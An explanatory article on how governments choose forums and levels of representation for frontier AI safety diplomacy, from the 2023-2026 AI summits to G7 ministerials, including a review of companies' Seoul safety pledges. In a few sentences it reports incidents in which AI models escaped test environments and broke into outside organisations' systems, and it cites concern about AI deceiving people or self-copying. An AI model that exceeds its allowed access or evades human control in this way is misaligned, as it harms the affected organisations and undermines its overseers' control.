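# Choosing a forum for frontier AI safety: ministers' talks, leaders' summits, the G7, the OECD and the UN

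## What are the levels and forums of AI diplomacy?

AI diplomacy is the negotiation between governments over how states and companies should build, test and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems that run on them. A handful of companies in a few countries build these models, which people use almost everywhere. Governments discuss them in forums ranging from the G7 (seven rich democracies, with the European Union also taking part) to the United Nations, which has 193 member states. A government that wants an agreement has to choose both a forum and the level of representative to send, from a software-testing specialist to a president.

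### Why governments negotiate at all

A government could regulate alone. The literature review *International AI Institutions* puts this first among five approaches. A state passes domestic rules, or restricts exports of the chips that AI needs, and lets the effects spread abroad. This works best for a state with a huge market or control over the supply chain, and most states have neither. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue that domestic rules alone can neither contain the risks of AI nor deliver its full benefits, and that matching rules make it easier for companies to build for a world market. A 2024 analysis by the Hinrich Foundation also cites trade as a reason to cooperate. The foundation wants to stop national AI rules from becoming barriers, spread access to expensive computing, and update shared ethical principles.

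None of that is about catastrophe, but by the autumn of 2026 the emphasis had moved. When France chaired a meeting of G7 digital ministers on 20 October, it argued that the risks of frontier models are global by nature because the models' development, deployment and effects cross borders (春夏冬, 2026, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, had given much the same reason a month earlier (CNA, *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*).

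Incidents that summer had made the argument concrete. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. The company called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). Anthropic then searched its own test records and reported that its Claude models had entered the systems of three other organisations through an internet connection that should have been closed (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The first two organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions. Meta reported a similar case, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In September, 22 leaders and ministers cited such break-ins as a reason to act (President of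 the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

### Officials, ministers and leaders

Officials and technical experts can work out whether two countries' tests of a model measure the same thing, or which agency to contact when something goes wrong. 春夏冬 lists the G7's four groups of officials whose work touches frontier AI safety: a digital and technology group, a group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, and a foreign ministries' group on cyber matters. These people know their subjects far better than anyone above them, but they work to instructions and can't commit their governments to a new policy.

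A ministerial is a meeting of ministers responsible for one field, such as finance or digital affairs. What they can promise there depends on what their departments control at home. In October 2026 Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said that the G7 intended to stage tabletop drills on AI risks, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis. The news came a day after finance ministers and central bank governors had met in Bangkok, according to EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026). Finance ministries and central banks can organise such drills because they already deal with banks and supervisors. The digital ministers who met five days later discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI and agreed to consider common methods of assessing risk, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.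 Digital ministers generally cannot give orders to a central bank or lift an export control.

A head of government can give way on one subject to gain on another, and can instruct several departments at once. techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports that at their summit in Evian in June 2026, the G7 leaders said they would task finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts with assessing together what frontier models could do to financial stability, productivity and jobs. It also reports that they discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for foreign access to advanced American models, after President Donald Trump had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. The access question involves national security, trade and alliance politics, and it is hard to think of a minister who is responsible for all three.

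Leaders can also settle wording that their officials could not. Boehm (2019), who was the Canadian prime minister's chief negotiator, recalls in *The value of the G7* that American negotiators at the 2018 summit in Charlevoix, Canada, questioned a reference to the "international rules-based order". The Americans accepted it after an unplanned discussion among the leaders. The drawback is that no one at a summit can overrule a leader who goes back on a text, as a superior could overrule an official. After the Charlevoix documents were published, Trump attacked the host on Twitter and tried to withdraw from the consensus.

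### How a text travels

Leaders write very little of what they sign at summits, because each has a sherpa, an official who prepares the summit and negotiates its text on the leader's behalf. The name comes from the guides who help mountaineers reach the top, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. In France, the president's diplomatic adviser traditionally does the job, with a senior foreign ministry official as deputy, or sous-sherpa, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025).

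The country holding the year's presidency picks the themes and decides how many ministerials to hold. Working groups of officials then work out the substance. Boehm counted about 34 negotiating groups under the French presidency of 2019, and the French Foreign Ministry planned for almost 60 working groups in 2026. Ministers meet and issue their own documents. The sherpas negotiate what the leaders will adopt, sometimes until the last night.

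A 2018 example shows how text on AI passes from ministers to leaders. Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, had made AI's effect on the future of work a theme of the year. In Montreal in March, the innovation ministers of the G7 (2018) agreed a statement in which they wrote that AI innovations "have the potential to introduce new sources of economic growth". In June, the leaders adopted a "common vision" for AI at Charlevoix. The passage quoted in Digital Watch's *G7 leaders agree on a common vision for the future of AI* repeats the ministers' phrase almost word for word and links it to a "human-centric approach to AI". The leaders also cited the Montreal statement by name. The shared phrase and the citation show that the leaders drew on the ministers' statement, though not how much the sherpas changed in between.

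According to Boehm, Canada negotiated the AI text in advance as one of seven separate agreements because it feared that members would not agree on the main communiqué. Members disagreed so deeply on climate and trade that the sherpas debated whether to attempt a negotiated communiqué or let the host publish a summary of the discussion. They attempted the communiqué, with a chair's statement in reserve, and reached agreement after an all-night session.

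Ministers also follow up on leaders' statements. In June 2025 the G7 leaders issued a statement on AI and prosperity, and in December their industry and digital ministers responded with practical steps for small firms in the *Industry, Digital and Technology Ministerial Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025). The G20, a larger group that includes China and India, works in a similar way at greater scale. India planned more than 200 meetings in around 60 cities for its 2023 presidency, and the sherpas spent three days in Hampi working on the draft leaders' declaration, according to International Business Times' *G20 Sherpas*.

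Officials have usually settled most of the wording before a meeting opens, so a state loses little by sending a junior delegate. Diplomats still treat the choice as a signal. A deputy can present a position and accept an agreed text but usually cannot make new concessions, so sending one suggests that the government expects no real bargaining or has a higher priority that week. The minister may also just have had a scheduling conflict.

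Japan's choices in 2026 show why the rank of a country's representative is only a slight guide to its priorities and almost no guide to a meeting's results. Japan sent a vice-minister, Noriko Horiuchi, to the digital ministers' meeting in Paris in May, and the full minister, Hisayuki Fujii, took part in October. The change may reflect rising concern, since unauthorised access to Japanese companies' systems had increased sharply and observers had attributed part of the rise to misuse of AI. But the October meeting was also online, which takes much less of a minister's time than a trip to Paris, and it produced the weaker document of the two. The minister's portfolio matters too, because under treaty law a foreign minister can commit a state as fully as its head of government can. Foreign ministers provided three of the 22 signatures on the September call, those for Bahrain, Türkiye and the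 United Arab Emirates.

### What a meeting can produce

The weakest outcome is a chair's statement, a summary that the host issues alone and that does not commit the other participants. The October meeting of digital ministers ended with one. It includes the option of a dedicated high-level group on frontier AI, but France recorded only that members had been able to consider the idea.

A joint declaration is a text that the participating governments have agreed to or signed, normally without legal force. The G7 digital and technology ministers agreed on one in May. It took months to negotiate and still lacked detail in places, mentioning AI's energy use only briefly, according to CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026). The September call is also a joint declaration, even though prime ministers and presidents signed it. The Hindustan Times' *World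 leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that it creates no agency, makes no testing compulsory and defines no threshold.

Company pledges come next because they reach the people who build the models, although a company that breaks its pledge usually risks only embarrassment. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary safety commitments from large American technology companies, and these became the basis of a G7 code of conduct, according to the Hinrich Foundation. Developers now publish reports on how they follow the code. Nineteen organisations reported in the first round, in April 2025, and 31 had done so by October 2026.

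A standard is a detailed technical specification from a specialist body, such as ISO and IEC at world level or ETSI and CEN-CENELEC in Europe. Companies can ignore a standard until a law, a regulator or a large customer requires compliance. The treaty is the highest level, and it binds every state that ratifies it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted a binding framework convention on AI in 2024.

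This order is based on legal force, which is only part of what makes an agreement work. A standard that a big market requires may well change more behaviour than a vague treaty. *International AI Institutions* observes that informal norms can spread widely. American policy has for some years favoured non-binding agreements over treaties.

### What states might do together

The same review sorts proposals for new AI bodies into seven institutional models, from building scientific consensus to sharing the technology's benefits. The safety of frontier models involves a fairly short list of tasks.

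Shared science means a common account of what the models can do and how they might fail. The usual template is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses evidence for governments without telling them what to do. Critics reply that almost two decades of international assessments preceded it, and that climate scientists never needed private companies' permission to study the atmosphere, whereas researchers who study digital technologies often can't get the data they need.

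Common evaluations are tests whose results mean the same thing in different countries. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 governments and the EU pledged to develop compatible safety testing, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Standards would turn good practice in safety testing and security into requirements that developers can follow and auditors can check.

Incident reporting means telling other governments when a model has caused harm or come close. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a research and policy body of mostly rich countries, already runs a public incident monitor. Its entry on the Claude break-ins, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary that an AI system wrote and that doesn't represent the OECD's official view. But the monitor logs events that are already public.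 A duty to report would go further by covering events that only the developer knows about, as was the case at first in July.

Verification means checking that a state or company does what it promised. It is probably the hardest job on the list, because the checker needs access to models, computers or records that their owners would rather keep private.

The last job is to take agreed action when a model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that governments have defined in advance as dangerous. The governments at Seoul promised to identify the points at which risks would be unacceptable without safeguards. The September signatories wanted UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This would bring states together, but the proposal leaves open what they would do next. Thresholds are also of little use without common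 evaluations, because states would have no agreed way to tell when a model had reached one.

### The forums

No single body does all of this. The table lists the main groups in which several governments meet. The AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023 and have a different host each time. The United States and China also hold direct talks outside these groups.

| Forum | Members | Usual level | Decision rule | Permanent staff |
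| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 | Seven countries, plus the EU | Leaders once a year; ministers and officials throughout | Consensus | None; the presidency supplies the resources |
| G20 | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union | Leaders once a year; ministers and officials throughout | Consensus | None; the presidency organises |
| AI summits | Whoever the host invites | Leaders and ministers | Each government chooses whether to sign | None; the host organises |
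| OECD | About 40 mostly high-income countries | Officials, with an annual ministerial | Consensus | Yes, in Paris |
| Council of Europe | 46 European countries | Officials and foreign ministers | Members adopt a treaty; each state decides whether to ratify | Yes, in Strasbourg |
| UN General Assembly | 193 countries | Ambassadors; leaders each September | Majority vote, though many resolutions pass without one | Yes, the UN Secretariat |

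## What did the AI summits achieve, and what changed as they grew?

Of the six forums in the table, only the AI summits began with frontier AI as their subject. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* that this is the main reason to keep them, because the G7, the G20, the OECD and the UN deal with AI more generally. One co-author, Henry de Zoete, led the British government's work on the first summit and negotiated for Britain at the second, so the memo is partly an insider's account.

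Each host sets the agenda as well as the guest list, and the four summits so far have differed a good deal.

| Summit | Official name | Governments behind the main texts | Most specific result on safety |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU | A plan for governments to test new models before release, with ten countries, the EU and AI companies taking part |
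| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Leaders: ten countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | Company pledges to publish safety frameworks; a ministerial plan to identify risk thresholds |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union | No new commitment on frontier models |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | About 90 countries and organisations | Voluntary measures and shared tools |

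### Bletchley Park: one summit, two groups

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted governments to agree that frontier AI carried serious risks and to start working on them together. The government had published five objectives, ranging from a shared understanding of the risks to joint research on testing, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). About 150 people came, including the heads of several technology companies. The American vice president, Kamala Harris, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, also attended, according to Gill's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*.

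On the first, more inclusive day, ministers and other representatives of the EU and 28 countries, including China, agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology as concerns. Their commitments were much weaker than this warning. They promised to build a shared body of evidence, develop their own national policies, cooperate where appropriate and meet again in 2024. They also backed a scientific assessment that became the International AI Safety Report.

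On the second day Sunak chaired a smaller session. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, the United States and the EU, along with companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta. They wanted governments to test frontier models before and after release, share the results where they could do so securely, and work towards common methods. The plan was formally only a chair's statement, although the government said that countries and companies had agreed to it.

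China was not on that list, although its vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended a ministerial meeting on the second day, his ministry told Reuters (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*). Britain had left Wu out of the official handshakes and the group photograph. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) places him at closed-door meetings of government leaders, so accounts differ slightly on which meeting he joined. China did not back the testing plan, and the ministry would not explain why.

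Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, had said the day before that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions of like-minded countries. Reuters said protocol might also have been a problem, since Wu was junior to the other participants. Some British lawmakers had objected to inviting China at all. The arrangement let Sunak get both Chinese and American signatures on a declaration about the danger while keeping the talks on testing with close partners, so the United States and China reached no agreement on testing.

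The testing plan started slowly. Four developers had agreed to give Britain's new AI Safety Institute access to their models before release, but in late April 2024 Politico reported that three had not yet done so, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The institute was then less than six months old, so this suggests delay more than failure.

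Some delegates suggested that governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, or test models early in training. Several wanted voluntary commitments to become law eventually. The UK government recorded an agreement to return to these ideas at the summits in South Korea and France.

### Seoul: leaders and ministers sign different texts

South Korea hosted the second summit with Britain as co-chair. *Major Commitments Launched at the AI Seoul Summit* (Ramage, 2024) describes the Koreans as facilitators. The agenda now covered innovation and inclusivity as well as safety. The organisers kept the two-group format from Bletchley, but this time each group produced its own text.

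The leaders met first, by video, on 21 May 2024. They represented the same ten countries and the EU that had taken part in Sunak's second-day session. Their text, published with the others in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), mostly sets a general direction. The leaders wanted national rules to work together, endorsed the G7's code of conduct and encouraged one another to set up AI safety institutes. In an annex, they stated their ambition to link these institutes in an international network.

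A day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a separate statement. Unlike the Bletchley list, theirs left out Brazil, China and Ireland and included Mexico and New Zealand. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) and The Independent both reported that China took part in the ministers' meetings but did not join their statement. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) states that China refrained from signing the Seoul Declaration, but that was the leaders' text, and China was not part of the leaders' session.

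The ministers went further than the leaders on frontier safety. They described two kinds of dangerous capability: helping non-state actors to make or use chemical or biological weapons, and evading human control, for instance when an AI system deceives people or copies itself without permission. They planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. The leaders' declaration has nothing as detailed, but it does include a commitment to "democratic values", a phrase missing from the ministers' statement, which Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates signed the next day.

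The most likely explanation is that thresholds are technical and the ministers' departments had been working on them. But the ministers had stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals and had no duty to adopt any. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* presented this as work for the coming months. Nine months later, the governments meeting in Paris issued a statement with no thresholds.

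### Did the companies keep their Seoul pledges?

The Seoul summit's most concrete result was a pledge by companies. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May, including American, European, Korean and Emirati firms. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI also signed, although China's government signed neither of the official texts. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

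Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. The text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight commitments. The companies agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced. They also agreed to explain what they would do when a model reached a threshold, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could bring the risk back down. They promised to be open about how they were carrying out these commitments, with exceptions for sensitive information.

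Publication is the easiest part to check. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 signatories with a framework: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six others have published no framework, including Mistral AI, the leading French developer. IBM only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) therefore counts eight of the 20 signatories as having broken their promise, including all three Chinese ones.

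The figure of 12 out of 20 overstates the summit's effect a little. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted such frameworks before Seoul, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* describes the commitments as drawing on them. So at most nine companies published a first framework because of the pledge, and some of those might have done so anyway.

The frameworks also varied in quality. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, graded the original 16 signatories around the deadline of 10 February 2025. It gave no company more than a B-minus and failed six, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short*. These letter grades depend heavily on the grader, and a later assessment with a fuller method is more informative.

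In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it left out and up to 100% on one it covered completely and in detail. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases like "may consider". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others checked it for consistency.

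Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33% and a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field's youth can't fully explain the low scores. The gap was wider on risk governance, which covers matters such as audits and who makes decisions. Copying the best practices there would have earned 75%, while the median company scored 20%.

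Stelling and colleagues chose a deliberately demanding benchmark, and much of what they looked for, such as a dedicated executive risk officer, was never in the Seoul text. An 18% score therefore doesn't mean that a company kept 18% of its Seoul pledge. But one of the companies' weakest areas matches a specific promise. In Seoul they accepted that outsiders or insiders should be able to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and their thresholds often relied on words like "severe" with no measure attached.

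The scores are also based only on documents, so a careful company could do badly because its paperwork was thin, and good paperwork could hide carelessness. Stelling and colleagues illustrate the second problem with xAI, which released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits, despite having committed to share evaluation results. xAI's final framework, published the next month, also dropped specific capability thresholds that had been in the draft, and Grok 4 had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber capabilities. The researchers also have a possible conflict of interest, because their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

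An earlier set of promises gives a rough comparison. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on the commitments the Biden administration collected from 2023, using only what the companies disclosed. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83.3%. On protecting model weights (the files that would let a thief run a copy of the model), the average fell to 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of them may protect their weights well but disclose little for security reasons, which leaves outsiders unable to check whether they kept the promise.

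Perhaps the best case for the Seoul commitments is that governments later built on them. Velasco and colleagues cite the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as an example. Companies that sign the code must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California requires large developers to publish theirs and can fine them up to $1 million per violation. These rules are close to what some delegates at Bletchley wanted when they spoke of putting voluntary commitments on a legal footing, though they came from lawmakers rather than the summits.

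The law is now making these documents fuller. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. The institute, which campaigns on AI risk, still found that the frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, properly independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. The pledge did produce documents, but there is much less evidence that the pledge has ever made a company hold back a model.

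### Paris: why the United States and Britain refused

France, under President Emmanuel Macron, held a larger summit with a broader agenda. It added tracks on the future of work and on innovation and culture, and made India co-chair. People from more than 100 countries attended, according to the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The United States sent its vice president, JD Vance, and China sent a vice-premier, Zhang Guoqing, who ranked well above its delegate to Bletchley.

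The signatories wanted wider access to AI, less market concentration and a global dialogue on governance, and the summit set up an observatory on AI's energy use. They praised Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety and noted the company pledges, but promised nothing new on dangerous capabilities. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, while the Law Gazette later counted 60 national governments. China signed. (The Paris Call of November 2026 is a different text.)

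The American government gave no formal reasons for refusing, so its motives have to be inferred from Vance's speech. Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and that he was there to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He also warned against cheap technology from authoritarian states. DW quotes him as saying that partnering with them "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". After that warning, it would have been odd for the United States to join China in a statement about inclusive AI.

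Explaining Britain's refusal to sign, a government spokesperson said that the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal well enough with harder questions of national security, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later Twycross (2025), a minister in the culture department, repeated the explanation almost word for word in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. Taken at face value, Britain's objection that the text was too vague about global governance is nearly the opposite of the American position, since Washington disliked the idea itself.

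Not everyone accepted Britain's stated reasons for not signing the Paris statement. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC that it was hard to pinpoint anything in the statement that the government disagreed with. Britain had signed vaguer texts, including the Bletchley Declaration, and it signed other Paris agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington, and LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) reports that it cited the government's own position on opportunity and security. The public record doesn't settle the matter, and the government could have both found the text weak on security and seen no point in annoying its main ally over it.

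### New Delhi: more signatures, fewer demands

India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government wanted to discuss how AI could help development and how countries that don't build frontier models could get computing, skills and data. Macron and other leaders attended. An official from the White House science office led the American delegation, a step down from the vice president.

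About 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The United States and Britain returned as signatories, and China signed too, so all three endorsed the same summit text for the first time since Bletchley.

Safety was one of seven themes in the declaration. The signatories called for AI to be made secure, trustworthy and robust through voluntary industry measures and a shared collection of technical tools. They did not repeat Bletchley's warning of catastrophic harm or take up the thresholds from Seoul. The companies' pledges changed in the same way. In Seoul they had promised not to release a model whose risks they could not contain. In New Delhi, leading developers promised to share anonymised data on how people use AI and to test their models better in more languages. Both pledges are useful, especially to a country with as many languages as India,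 but neither limits what a company may build.

At the summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, also rejected global governance of AI. His government could sign the declaration without contradicting him because the text did not establish any form of governance.

### Did the series drift from safety?

Critics of the later summits had an easy case, since even the word "safety" was dropped from the title after Bletchley. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called Paris a missed opportunity. A month before Paris, Velasco and colleagues had warned that the summits' focus might drift as rival forums appeared. They thought a broad agenda would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into older disputes, such as how to regulate social media. They also doubted that every topic needed coordinated action at this level.

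Defenders of the broader agenda reply that many governments never wanted a meeting only about frontier risk. In the UK government's own record of Bletchley, many participants asked for action on present harms such as disinformation and bias, and developing countries worried about access to the technology. The declaration they signed there opens with growth, development and human rights before turning to frontier models. Velasco and colleagues accept that an agenda about danger alone may look too negative, and that adding opportunities could attract more participants. On this view, the broader agendas in Paris and New Delhi gave most countries a reason to attend.

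The growth in signatures fits the reply, but the behaviour of the big powers fits it less well. China signed at Bletchley even though the agenda was narrow. The United States declined to sign in Paris despite the wider agenda, but its government had changed when Trump took office three weeks earlier. It signed again in New Delhi, probably at least as much because the text was undemanding as because the agenda was broad.

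In 2023 and 2024, the specific promises came from smaller or different groups, not from the full summits: 11 governments and some companies on testing, 16 companies on frameworks, and a ministers' group without China on thresholds. The full group at Bletchley had agreed only on the problem. The summits after Seoul differed mainly in lacking a smaller group with its own task. France and India could have kept such a session alongside their wider programmes, but chose not to make it the centre of their summits. Four meetings are too few to show whether broad membership always makes agreements shallower.

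### Proposals for reform

Velasco and colleagues want to restore that missing group. They propose two tracks. The first would deal only with the governance of advanced AI, which they define as systems at least as capable as today's best, and would bring together the states that matter most for it. The second would cover AI in the public interest, include more guests, and let the host shape the agenda freely. They say any political declaration should come mainly from the first track.

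They suggest choosing members of the first track by criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, legal authority over leading developers, expert talent and regulation, and reviewing the criteria from time to time. Their provisional list has 16 members: the 11 governments from the leaders' sessions at Bletchley and Seoul, plus China, India, the Netherlands, Spain and the United Arab Emirates. Leading AI companies would also take part, perhaps as observers.

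The memo goes through five features of the series and sets out options for each.

| Feature | Options | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Host | Fixed rotation; bidding; rotation between regions; joint hosts | Bidding within a regional rotation, with two years' notice |
| Staff | The host's own team; a small core team that stays on; a full independent secretariat | A small core team, which could grow later |
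| Participants | The host decides; fixed members; fixed members plus guests; open to all | Two tracks |
| Agenda | The host decides; parallel workstreams; three successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | A plan over several years from three successive hosts, with a steering committee |
| Frequency | Once a year with working groups; about every six months; once a year with an interim meeting | Once a year, with an interim meeting of experts and ministers |

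Most of these choices are meant to give the series continuity while leaving the hosts in control. Britain, for example, promised that later summits would return to the harder ideas listed at Bletchley, but it could not control France's agenda, and there was no permanent staff to follow up. A full secretariat would solve that, but it would require long negotiations and make the series somewhat less flexible. It would also have to be based somewhere, and the obvious candidates have drawbacks. Velasco and colleagues point out that China, for example, does not belong to the OECD, so it might not trust a secretariat there.

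The plan's weak point is how members would be chosen. Any small group invites the complaint that a few powerful countries are deciding for everyone else, and the membership criteria would need negotiating. According to the memo, the second track and regular contact with the UN would give other countries a voice, but that may not satisfy a government excluded from the track where the important decisions are made. A better format also can't make an unwilling power agree to anything, and Velasco and colleagues themselves say that sustained political will matters more than any particular design.

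Governments have adopted little of what the memo proposed. Under its timetable, they would have named the next three hosts and started on a secretariat within six months, but at the end of 2026 the series still has no permanent staff. The summits have slowed to one a year, as the memo advised. Switzerland is due to host the next one in Geneva in 2027, which fits the memo's advice to favour neutral venues so that the major AI powers will come.

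## What do G7 ministers do that G7 leaders do not?

It is easier to tell how much the delegates' rank mattered at the G7 than at the AI summits, which changed host, guest list and agenda every time. In 2026 the same seven countries and the EU discussed AI three times under the French presidency. Digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May, leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June, and digital ministers met again online on 20 October.

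Events between the meetings could explain a difference between the two texts just as well as the rank of the people who agreed them. The United States cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models three days before the Evian summit began, and over the summer several developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems.

| | Ministers, 29 May | Leaders, 15–17 June | Ministers, 20 October |
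| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main text on frontier AI or AI security | Part of a four-page joint declaration | Three sentences in a statement on economic growth | Chair's statement |
| Risks | Design flaws, weak security, and misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and radiological capabilities | Unspecified risks, including to finance | Similar misuses, plus unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control |
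| Next step | Talks on comparing methods of risk assessment | Finance ministers, central banks and cyber experts to discuss risks and share information | Several possible ways to coordinate, among them a high-level group |
| Left out | Frontier models by name, incident reporting, access to models | Weapons, testing, access to models | Any decision on the high-level group |

### Paris: detail on the smaller subjects

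The G7 ministers listed secure AI as the first of four priorities, ahead of small firms' use of AI, the digital sector's use of resources, and the protection of children online. They recognised that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They mainly responded by promising to start discussions, during the French presidency, on making methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The discussions would include the OECD and members of an international network of government testing institutes.

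The ministers' declaration doesn't use the word "frontier" or mention models acting against their developers' intentions, the reporting of incidents to other governments, or decisions about who may use the strongest models. The ministers were far more specific on subjects their working groups had prepared. They had a shared vocabulary for describing how open an AI model is, a tool for small firms to check whether they are ready for AI, and a French open-source program that combines several detectors of AI-generated content.

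Dawn's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* reports that energy was a sticking point with the United States. The final text covers AI's energy consumption but not its wider environmental impact. The published declaration still contains two stray square brackets in the passage on energy. Diplomats bracket wording they have not yet agreed, so these are probably left over from a late compromise.

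Britain presented the meeting mainly as a deal on children, in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*. That was fair, since the ministers' most substantial agreement was a common set of principles for protecting minors. Even the digital portfolio can belong to more than one department. Japan sent two vice-ministers, one from its Digital Agency and one from its internal affairs ministry, according to the agency's *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2026).

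### Evian: three sentences and a lunch

Nineteen days later, the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026) covered frontier AI in three sentences. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" its opportunities and risks with supervisors, financial institutions and technology companies. They asked the financial authorities' Cyber Expert Group to share more information and identify good practice. They also encouraged more dialogue between cybersecurity agencies and the institutions in other G7 groups.

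None of these tasks went to the digital ministers, who had just written about AI security. The leaders instead gave them an instruction about children. In the G7's *Leaders' call on a safer digital space for minors* (2026), the leaders welcomed the principles from Paris and asked the ministers to meet regularly and assess progress by the end of the year. The leaders set no deadline for the work on frontier AI.

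The leaders also endorsed some work that officials had begun without them. HM Treasury (2025) had published a statement on AI by the Cyber Expert Group eight months before the summit. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) points out that the leaders' texts did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary reporting scheme for developers. The ministers had praised the scheme in May.

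An article in *G7 France*, a collection of essays for the summit, urged the leaders to accept one another's pre-deployment assessments of high-risk AI agents, which would have let a developer rely on one government's assessment in several countries. The leaders' three sentences include no such agreement.

In the call on children, the leaders wrote that policymaking "benefits from" shared data and common standards for measuring effects on minors. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, gives the summit more credit, describing this passage as a unanimous agreement to share data and adopt common standards for assessing AI models. The passage was not an agreement on testing frontier models.

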